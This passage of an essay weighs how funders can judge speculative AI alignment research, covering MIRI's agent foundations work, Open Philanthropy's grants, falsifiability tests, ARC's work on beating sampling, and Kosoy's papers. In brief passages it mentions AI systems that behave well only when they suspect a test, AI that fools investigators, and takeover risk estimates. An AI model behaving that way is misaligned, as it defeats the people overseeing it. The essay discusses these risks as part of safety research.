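Soares also listed the drawbacks of withholding results, including that prospective donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support. He thought MIRI could now accept these drawbacks partly because money had become less of a constraint. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, which MIRI received for a published result, had presumably eased that constraint and so made it easier for MIRI to withhold the results that donors might have used to judge its later work.

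The 2019 grant followed three months later. The table compares what an outsider could see at that point with the looser version of the renewal condition, under which any one of these might have been enough.

| What Open Philanthropy would probably need to see | What was public by February 2019 |
|---|---|
| A stronger, easier-to-evaluate case for relevance | A very positive review of logical induction, but advisers who remained sceptical in 2017 and a policy of keeping most new research private |
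| Impressive results from the machine-learning programme | A change of focus to projects that sought an alternative to standard machine learning |
| New benefits of some other kind | None that Open Philanthropy named in explaining the 2017 or 2019 grant |

The second row fits particularly poorly with Open Philanthropy's hopes. In 2016 Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's research might improve by moving closer to modern machine learning. But the project that most excited Soares was an attempt to build AI on foundations that did not depend on gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors.

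As far as the public record shows, nobody tested the condition at the time and in the way that Open Philanthropy had described. Arguably, the 2017 review tested it a year early, and it did strengthen the case for the quality of MIRI's research. But the case does not seem to have become easier to evaluate, because it depended on an anonymous expert's opinion and MIRI then stopped publishing most of its work. Open Philanthropy's internal rules required staff to check their earlier predictions before renewing a grant, so it may have reassessed the case privately, but it did not mention doing so when it announced the 2019 or 2020 grant.

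### MIRI's verdict on its own research

MIRI's public statements became less optimistic while the grants grew. In December 2019, MIRI reported steady progress on its newer projects but disappointment with their concrete results. It received the largest grant in 2020, and by December of that year Soares had concluded that the projects had largely failed.

MIRI quoted Soares as unsure whether the project had failed because the researchers carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. The failure would be evidence against the basic idea only if the theory was wrong, and Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the idea. MIRI deserves credit for abandoning its main project when it had just received its largest grant. But outsiders learned less from the failure than they could have, because they did not have the technical details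 that might have helped them choose among the explanations.

Soares had expected the privacy policy to speed up research considerably. But Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secret research lacked the feedback loops of public research, which he thought slowed it down significantly. MIRI's researchers had always assumed that a good enough idea would lead to something, but it was unclear, at least to him, what would happen.

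MIRI continued to support its agent foundations team after 2020 but made no effort to expand it. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that researchers, "including at MIRI", had made little progress on alignment compared with what was needed. It put policy and communications first because it no longer expected the field to solve alignment in time. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was still what MIRI could do best in the longer term, and wanted it to do more technical work that could support regulation.

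The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. In its newsletter, MIRI praised the team's work but explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic about getting significant results soon enough, because AI was advancing quickly. Its leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding. By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) had concluded that alignment research, including its own, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

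This history is evidence against the harshest criticism of MIRI, which is that somebody would have found a reason to continue the work whatever happened. MIRI's leaders stopped supporting the team even though they had spent much of their careers promoting this research. But they did so because they thought time was running out, not because they had concluded that the theory was mistaken or unnecessary. Someone who believes alignment is hopeless without better theory can accept everything MIRI said in 2024 and argue that the world should therefore stop building more powerful AI, which is close to what MIRI now argues.

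Opinions inside MIRI also differed. When a donor asked why anyone should support MIRI rather than other organisations, an employee, speaking only for themselves, replied in *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that the agent foundations team had been a "slam dunk at the time" and that many of its ideas had become fundamental to discussions of agency in AI. This view is compatible with MIRI's official verdict, since a theory can influence how people think and still arrive too late to make AI safer. But it gives a donor very little to check, because many things can influence a discussion.

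By the end of 2025, MIRI was doing only a small amount of technical alignment research. Its middle estimate for spending in 2026 was about $8 million, of which it expected to spend $2.3 million on research (MIRI, 2025). The research category now included most of its work on how governments could stop the development of superintelligence.

### What the advisers said about deep learning

The most testable judgement in Open Philanthropy's 2016 explanation was that agent foundations was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed on this. It defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

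The advisers' 20-year period ends in 2036. In late 2026 the most capable AI systems are still built with deep learning. They have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, they often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Whether this already counts as transformative is debatable, but the situation the advisers described is much more likely than it seemed in 2016. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away, which falls within that period.

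The other half of the judgement, that agent foundations would be of little use in this situation, is harder to assess. Soares wrote in 2018 that machine-learning researchers did not use logical induction or MIRI's decision theory, and that the theories were not meant for that. He valued them because they made people less confused. In its 2024 strategy accounts, MIRI did not claim that the theories had since helped anyone align a deep-learning system. That fits what the advisers expected, though a late benefit is still possible. MIRI's leaders now seem to agree with the advisers that the research is unlikely to help in time, but they blame a lack of time rather than the research's relevance, which the advisers doubted.

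A donor could have used the advisers' judgement long before 2026, without assessing any theorems. Suppose agent foundations research is worth 10 units if transformative AI comes late or by another route, and 1 unit if deep learning produces it within 20 years. A donor who thinks the deep-learning outcome is 20% likely should value the research at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 units. If rapid progress in deep learning raises that estimate to 60%, the value falls to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 units.

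Deep learning advanced quickly during the years of the grants, and Soares reported in 2018 that many people at MIRI were somewhat alarmed by its speed. By the advisers' reasoning, this progress should have lowered the value of agent foundations, but Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI. Although Open Philanthropy could have argued that most of the money no longer paid for agent foundations, much of it paid for a search for alternatives to gradient descent, which also depended on deep learning not producing advanced AI first. Open Philanthropy did not mention the 2016 judgement when it explained the later grants.

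### Who funds agent foundations now

Open Philanthropy made no general-support grants to MIRI after 2020. This may not reflect a judgment of the research, because MIRI had large reserves, was reducing its research and did not hold another fundraiser until late 2025. Dustin Moskovitz gave to MIRI in 2026, but MIRI had turned to policy by then, so his gift was not a return to funding agent foundations.

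Other evidence suggests a wider retreat. In 2024 a grantmaker gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, the grantmaker's explanation, said that large AI safety funders had been moving from agent foundations to applied research. The grantmaker thought speculative basic research deserved support because it was neglected, but did not know how to evaluate it and preferred to defer to experts. Nora Ammann, a co-founder of PIBBSS, replied that she had not been entirely happy with its concrete results after the first two years. She had seen many intriguing theories come to nothing because the researchers had no way to test them against real systems, and she wanted future theories to make testable predictions.

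Open Philanthropy may not have retreated only because it was disappointed with the results. One critic in the field believed that it would no longer fund MIRI or most of the people who had shaped AI safety, and blamed a fear of controversy. Another commenter thought the funder had few staff for technical grants and made few of them. If either was right, the retreat is weaker evidence about the value of agent foundations than it appears to be.

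Some money still reaches the field. Jaan Tallinn, who defended MIRI's cause to Karnofsky in 2011, finances grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes the Agent Foundations Field Network, and a copy of its grant list on Longterm Wiki shows $79,000 for the network's work on algorithm design. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), the fund allocated about $29 million to AI that year, so this grant was less than 0.3% of that amount. The UK government's AI Security Institute has also offered up to £1 million for alignment research through *The Alignment Project*.

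The shortage does not extend to AI safety funding as a whole. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) projected that donations would be much higher in 2026 than in 2025, and that Coefficient Giving would more than double its own. None of the large funders it profiled listed agent foundations as a priority. Tallinn and Moskovitz were backing a new fund, Lightcone Commons, which planned to distribute around $20 million in its first round and could in principle support agent foundations work.

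A little over a month after leaving MIRI, Demski had not found a grant. He decided to continue with agent foundations anyway, mainly by studying when one intelligent system can trust another, and invited readers to pay him through the subscription site Patreon. He wrote that he would much rather have the support of many people who already thought his work was important than regularly justify it in grant applications.

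## Which tests separate a long shot from an unfalsifiable project

Supporters who already believe in a project can spare its researchers a lot of paperwork, but they may not notice when it stops making progress. A funder who wants to notice has to decide in advance what to look for. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1930s about the similar problem of how to tell a scientific theory from one that merely sounds scientific.

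### Popper, Lakatos and the missing date

Karl Popper argued in 1934 that a scientific theory must rule something out. Einstein's general theory of relativity implied that the Sun would bend starlight by a particular amount, so astronomers could have refuted it at the 1919 eclipse by finding no such bending. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology. An Adlerian could blame feelings of inferiority both when a man drowned a child and when another man died trying to save one.

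Some claims are impossible to refute because of their form. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no search, however long, refutes "there is a black swan somewhere". The claim that a precise theory of rationality exists has the same form as the second claim.

A funder can get a testable claim out of a research plan by adding a date and a budget. The plan alone makes no claim that could be false, as defenders of agent foundations point out, but two years of work could refute "three researchers will find a precise theory that covers this simple case within two years". Popper wanted scientists to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory, and a funder can ask researchers to agree beforehand which results would refute a claim like this one.

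Imre Lakatos, a younger colleague of Popper's, thought we should judge research programmes rather than single theories. In a research programme, scientists keep certain central assumptions and change others when a prediction fails. They are often right to do so. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury also strayed, and Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated where to look for Neptune, proposed another unknown planet, which he called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit without it.

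Lakatos called a programme progressive if its changes lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if researchers only adjust it to fit what they have already seen. This distinction is hard to apply early on. Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and later did the same for Mercury. Astronomers found the first planet, Neptune, but the second, Vulcan, turned out not to exist.

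The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos did not say how long to wait before abandoning a degenerating programme. Lakatos accepted that such a programme can recover. In 1815, for example, William Prout suggested that the weights of all atoms were whole multiples of the weight of hydrogen. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute him until chemists discovered a century later that it was a mixture of atoms weighing about 35 and 37. Feyerabend asked why, if a programme can recover after a hundred years, people should not wait a little longer.

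Lakatos replied that people may stick with a degenerating programme as long as they are honest about its record, but that research foundations should refuse to pay for it. This is a good answer for a funder, which doesn't need a theory of science to decide when to give up because it can consider what else the money could do. Open Philanthropy tried to set such a date with its renewal condition for MIRI.

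Theories that predict nothing observable need a different standard. In a dialogue on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alex Altair and Elizabeth discussed how such theories win acceptance. Early in the twentieth century, mathematicians shared a vague idea of an "effective method", a calculation that a person could actually carry out, and they proposed several formal definitions of it. Turing then described his machines, which other mathematicians found convincing. Over the next few years, they proved that each rival definition was either equivalent to Turing's or covered only part of it. This agreement was somewhat like a surprising prediction that came true, because nobody had designed the definitions to match.

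Altair expected that any success in agent foundations would lead readers to agree that somebody had "nailed it". When Elizabeth asked whether the field had yet reduced anyone's confusion, Altair said no.

### Five tests and the successes they would have missed

The most direct test is to ask researchers, before funding them, what result would make them stop and by when. "If we lose hope" is not a useful answer, because it leaves the decision to the people with the strongest reasons to continue. But this test would probably have rejected Francisco Mojica, a microbiologist who described odd repeated DNA sequences in a salt-loving microbe in 1993. At the start he could hardly have said what would count as failure, because he did not know what the sequences did. He spent about ten years working out that they were part of an immune system, which other scientists later turned into the gene-editing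 tool CRISPR.

A funder can also look for intermediate results that are recognised by experts whose careers and friendships don't depend on the programme. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper passed this test in 2016, when a specialist in proof-checking software praised it. Alfred Wegener would have failed it, because until the 1960s most geologists dismissed his 1912 argument that the continents move.

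Researchers who want to make AI safer should be able to name something measurable in a present-day AI system that their theory has implications for, even if they have no finished application. Turing would have failed the equivalent test in 1936, because there were no electronic computers for his theory to describe.

At renewal, the funder can check which directions the researchers have abandoned and why. Such a record shows that they can recognise failure, and the reasons tell other people what not to try again. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* complains that researchers in the field fail and leave without showing that the task was impossible or unlikely to succeed. It is hard to name a historical success that would have failed this test, apart from programmes too new to have a record. Even Johannes Kepler, who was very attached to his ideas, gave up a model of Mars's orbit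 because it disagreed with the observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon.

Finally, the funder can ask whether outside groups are building on the work. If researchers with other funding and other goals use a result, they have probably found it useful. But good work can also go unused for decades. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in peas in 1866, and hardly anyone built on them until 1900.

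These cases do not show that the tests are bad. Suppose a funder is considering 100 projects, five of which would be hits. If 60% of the hits and 20% of the other projects pass a test, 22 projects remain, including three hits. The test rejects two hits, but a funder who could afford only 22 grants would find about one hit by choosing at random.

The famous exceptions also fail different tests. Turing's work had no computer to apply to, but mathematicians recognised its value at once. Wegener had few expert supporters, but people could check his claim by measuring whether Greenland was moving. A funder would therefore do better to count how many of the five tests a project passes than to insist on all of them. At renewal, though, the funder should insist that researchers describe what failure would look like. They have had time to learn this by then, and if they still cannot describe it, the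 funder has no way to tell their project from an unfalsifiable one.

### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, studies heuristic arguments, which estimate the result of a calculation without proving it. For example, someone might guess that about half of all large numbers have an even number of prime factors, because there is no apparent reason for even counts to be more common than odd ones, or the reverse.

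ARC used to focus on getting AI systems to report what they know. For example, if a burglar tampers with a security camera, a model trained to predict the footage may forecast a normal picture even if it has in some sense detected the robbery. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes finding this problem philosophically sensible but having trouble turning it into experiments on existing models. In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around the narrower goal of beating random sampling at estimating what a neural network will do. ARC says in *competing with sampling* that it made the change because the new goal is more concrete and more closely tied to useful applications.

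Sampling means running a network on random inputs and averaging the results. It works badly for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. It then happens on average once in 10^18 inputs, and a tester would need about that many runs to see it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the estimates.

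ARC wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that they never rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average output close to 1. A mechanistic estimate that started from an average of 0 would account for those 100 inputs but hardly change for the rest, unless the network's structure gave a reason to expect the same output from them. ARC intends this caution for AI systems that behave well only when they suspect a test.

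*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reported ARC's first large success with this approach, on simple neural networks with random weights. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and estimates how each layer changes it, tracking the averages, the correlations between units, and higher-order measures of how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

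For a network with n units in each layer, sampling with a typical error of ε takes about 1/ε² runs of about n² steps each:

sampling: n² / ε² steps

ARC's method: n / ε² steps

Wu and colleagues proved that the faster time holds for networks of fixed depth, under some technical assumptions and if ε is small enough. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their methods beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

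Any programmer can check this result without having an opinion about superintelligence. It also concerns neural networks, which developers build. But a network with random weights has not learned anything, and the method becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order of measure the method tracks. If K is 3, doubling the depth multiplies this limit by eight.

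Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he called the research a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He estimated that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the bet fails, he thought there was a significant probability that ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months.

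The bet combines two claims. The first is that every pattern in a computation has a good explanation. Like the claim that a black swan exists, it can't be disproved by a failed search. A researcher at ARC, speaking personally, said that when a heuristic argument fails, there is a more sophisticated argument that would explain the failure. The second claim is that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network. This claim can be shown to be false, and Christiano gave it less than even odds. He said ARC is prepared to abandon any method that scales less well than training does.

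He also named the milestone of explaining the networks in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained models. One of the larger ones has only 432 parameters, and ARC could not yet explain even the simplest. A commenter replied that they had already computed these networks' accuracy exactly from the weights, but supplied an AI-written summary and kept the code private. For a milestone like this, someone has to judge whether an explanation counts, preferably not the person who produced it.

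Other parts of the plan are much less developed. The ARC researcher wrote that to align a powerful AI, the organisation would need to find the structure that training creates in a network, deal with real data instead of random inputs, and state mathematically which behaviour is good. ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure, the researcher wrote, and continued failure there would be a "huge red flag". Deciding what to align an AI to was the most neglected part, and it would be years before ARC could test its techniques for doing so.

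ARC therefore comes closer than MIRI did to saying what failure would look like. But Christiano did not put a number on the "significant probability" or say what ARC would do if it had still not explained AlgZoo after a year, and a funder could ask him for both.

### Kosoy, Dovetail and the Alignment Project

Vanessa Kosoy, whose unfinished draft divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016, leads what she calls the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents that learn, with proofs of how well they will perform.

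*Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) addresses a small part of this problem, predicting the next symbol in a sequence. The ideal method, Solomonoff induction, can't be run on any computer. Deep learning predicts very well in practice, but few theorems bound the number of mistakes it will make. Kosoy looked for algorithms that run quickly and have such a bound for highly repetitive sequences.

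One of her examples is the Thue–Morse sequence. It begins with 0, and at each step one adds a copy of everything so far with the 0s and 1s swapped:

0 → 01 → 0110 → 01101001

The sequence never settles into a repeating cycle, but a short set of copying instructions produces it. If a sequence of length n needs m such instructions, Kosoy's main algorithm makes at most about m log n mistakes. For a sequence like this one, m grows only as fast as log n. With a million symbols, log n is about 20 (in base 2), so the limit is about 20 × 20 = 400 mistakes, ignoring a constant factor, compared with about 500,000 for random guessing.

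Experts in sequence prediction can judge this paper without knowing anything about AI safety. Kosoy compares her guarantee with one that other researchers published in 1992. She also proved an exact condition for when a measure of complexity allows a predictor that makes few mistakes. Roughly, not too many sequences can be simple by that measure. If a proposed measure fails this condition, no algorithm can achieve few mistakes with it, so researchers know when to drop it.

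The paper gives a small example of a researcher moving on for a stated reason. Kosoy began with a measure that depends on the base used to write positions in the sequence, such as 2 or 3. The choice of base can make a large difference, and there is usually no reason to prefer one, so she adopted the measure based on copying instructions. She left a variant of the first measure for a sequel, *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026), which appeared in July. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) followed in September and concerns a trade-off between a predictor's efficiency and how rich a class of sequences it can handle.

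The link to existing AI is the weakest point. Language models also predict the next symbol, but Kosoy proposes different algorithms rather than explaining how language models work. Her introduction to the first paper does not mention alignment. Even if a specialist praised the paper, a donor would still doubt whether good mathematics will make anyone safer, as with the reviews of MIRI's papers. It is also too early to know whether other groups will use these results. The *Agent foundations* index on the forum LessWrong lists introductions by other researchers to infra-Bayesianism, her older theory of reasoning with incomplete hypotheses, and one "mostly critical review" of it.

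Dovetail, Altair's research group, aims more generally to understand the nature of AI agents through basic mathematics. The index shows that Altair reviewed one Dovetail fellowship in March 2025, advertised another that August and announced talks by its fellows in January 2026. The number of researchers trained is easy to count, but it is little evidence for the theory. Altair's standard of success is a definition that readers immediately find convincing, which would be easy to recognise. There is no matching standard of failure, because someone might always find the definition later. Dovetail could create one by setting a deadline for Altair's stated aim of making testable predictions about AI systems.

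The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds separate projects with different aims, not a single theory that could fail, so the tests apply to each grant. For example, the institute helped fund Kosoy's first 2026 paper. It could reasonably ask her which result would connect sequence prediction to the safety of an AI system, and when she expects to know whether such a result exists.

### Whether the field needs experiments at all

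In June 2026, Fernand0 argued in the LessWrong series *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations* that it makes no sense to demand more empirical grounding from the field. Fernand0 compared agent foundations to the theory of computation, which engineers apply but do not improve when they build a computer. If a general theory of agency is possible, Fernand0 reasoned, it will likewise be a self-contained body of concepts and proofs. If it isn't, in Fernand0's view, researchers should clear up the confusion and then do experiments on whatever remains, but should not call the result agent foundations.

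*Bunk in AF*, another post in the series, explains why believers and sceptics can seem to agree about the field. Both may say that some of its work is worthless, but the believer expects many failed attempts before a new theory succeeds, while the sceptic thinks the whole subject is an illusion. Both may also say that some of the work would be more valuable with experiments. The sceptic wants to rescue that work from the field, while the believer wants to remove it so that the field can concentrate on theory.

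A reader objected that many people want to use agent foundations to solve alignment, and that a solution has to describe the systems that pose the problem. Fernand0 agreed that such a solution would be the most satisfying outcome, but thought a theory could conceivably cover only some powerful yet simple agents and still help people avoid dangers from more complicated ones.

An example from geometry helps reconcile them. Euclid's theorems follow from his axioms, so no measurement can refute them. But physicists found that space near a heavy object does not obey those axioms exactly, so precise calculations there require a different geometry. Fernand0 is right that experiments cannot make a mathematical theory more valid, but they can show whether it applies, and a donor who wants safer AI is paying for a theory that applies. Fernand0 accepts that experiments could help people decide which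 parts of the theory are worth pursuing, but considers that work outside the field. That classification doesn't matter to a funder as long as somebody does the work.

*agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, also from June 2026, gives an example of the danger. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, introduced "boundaries" by describing an employee who either can or can't keep work separate from private life. He later defined them using Markov blankets, a concept from probability theory that separates the inside of a system from its surroundings. The critic liked the original idea but worried that the mathematics made it seem more precise than it was. A theorem about Markov blankets could be correct and still give no evidence that they describe the boundary between a person's work and private life.

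### When proofs become cheap

This worry matters more now that AI systems can prove theorems that experts had tried and failed to prove. In the example at the start, a valuable programme had a 60% chance of producing an impressive theorem and a worthless one had a 30% chance. Suppose AI raises these chances to 95% and 90%. A theorem then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and the donor's confidence that the programme is valuable rises only from 10% to about 10.5%.

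If a machine can attempt a proof overnight, the absence of a theorem becomes more informative, because a lack of time or staff is a weaker explanation for it. The likelihood ratio for this absence is 0.05 / 0.10, or 0.5, which lowers the donor's confidence to about 5%.

Theorists are already using AI in their research. According to the acknowledgements in Kosoy's first 2026 paper, AI wrote most of the sections after the introduction from her notes. Christiano was hiring somebody to automate as much of ARC's research as possible. ARC was excited that it could now make progress on some of its main problems by improving a score, which AI systems are good at. But it was not sure it would learn anything general from solutions that AI had mostly written.

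AI can make it easier to test definitions as well as theorems. A researcher who hopes that a definition has some property can ask an AI to look for a counterexample. The AI could also check whether several rival definitions are equivalent, which took mathematicians years in Turing's time. If they were all equivalent, that would be some evidence that researchers had found a real concept.

But rival definitions can agree with one another and still describe no real system. A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that this is ARC's basic problem. To decide whether an employee acted as a manager intended, one must know the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and whether the employee should have asked. The commenter did not think these facts could be found inside a model, even with a complete explanation of its calculations.

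Christiano partly accepted this. He expected that a system such as ARC's could estimate the chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, without anyone having to define what it means for an AI to "try" to take over. That would cover many cases, but not an AI that fooled the investigators, and he agreed that somebody would eventually have to do the philosophical work. He also doubted that AI would do it in time, because its conceptual research might remain "slop" that only looks good. If he is right, proofs will become easy to produce well before good definitions do, and a funder should focus mostly on whether the definitions fit.

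### Staged grants, prizes and payment after results

A funder can write good tests and still ignore them when a grant comes up for renewal, so it helps to choose a form of funding that makes the tests hard to ignore.

A staged grant pays for a short first period and continues only if the project meets a condition. This saves money on failures only if the condition is related to the project's value. Suppose each programme costs £1 million over five years and one in ten is valuable. A funder with £10 million could pay for ten programmes in full, or it could give 25 programmes £200,000 each for a first year and then continue with the quarter that pass a test. An informative test passes 70% of valuable programmes and 20% of worthless ones, while an uninformative test passes 25% of both.

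| How the funder spends £10 million | Programmes started | Valuable programmes completed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Full funding from the start | 10 | 1.0 |
| Staged, with an informative test | 25 | 1.75 |
| Staged, with an uninformative test | 25 | 0.6 |

If the test is uninformative, funding in stages is worse than paying in full, because the funder stops most of the valuable programmes after a year. This is a serious risk for theory whose value shows late. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute reduced it by making the first review lenient and the second strict.

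Prizes pay only for success, so researchers bear the risk. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree. The target was clear enough that a clockmaker, John Harrison, could compete with astronomers who expected to find longitude from the stars. But his work took decades, and he lived partly on advances from the board that ran the prize. Few theorists could work that long for a prize they might never win.

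ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge, a prize for alignment theory, offers at least $100,000 for algorithms that improve on ARC's own. The contest opened with networks of eight hidden layers, twice as many as in ARC's best-known experiment, so it tests ARC's methods where they are weak. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best algorithms to avoid it. If sampling keeps winning, that will be public evidence against ARC's view.

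Anyone can verify a numerical score, but people can exploit it. ARC warned contestants that they could cheat its tool for counting computing steps, and made them responsible for not doing so. It also set aside $10,000 and $20,000 for the methods that most improve its understanding, whatever their score. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC chooses these methods at its discretion and is less interested in opaque code that an AI has optimised. These prizes reward what ARC actually wants to know, but they also make ARC the judge of research based on its own ideas. An outside panel could reduce that problem.

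Agent foundations would be harder to fund this way. A funder offering a prize for a definition of agency would have no score to use and would have to rely entirely on judges. The funder could still offer a prize for a narrower result, such as correctly predicting in advance how an unfamiliar AI system will revise its beliefs.

Retroactive funding pays for work after it has proved useful. Vitalik Buterin, the second-largest donor on MIRI's list, has promoted the idea for public goods such as free software, because people find it easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be useful. Investors can fund researchers in the meantime in exchange for a share of any later payment, but they might wait decades, since even Mendel's work went unrecognized for 34 years.

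This approach would spare a funder from judging a theory when it is most uncertain. After ten years, the funder could see whether outside groups had used the theory and whether its predictions about real systems had come true. But the funder still couldn't observe a catastrophe that didn't happen, so it would be paying for influence and accuracy rather than for safety. It could also be tempted to declare a favourite theory useful, so it would need to set the standard before the work began. For a new theory, a funder could reasonably combine a small grant for a year or two, a public list of predictions about existing AI systems, and a much larger payment later if independent judges found that enough of the predictions were right.
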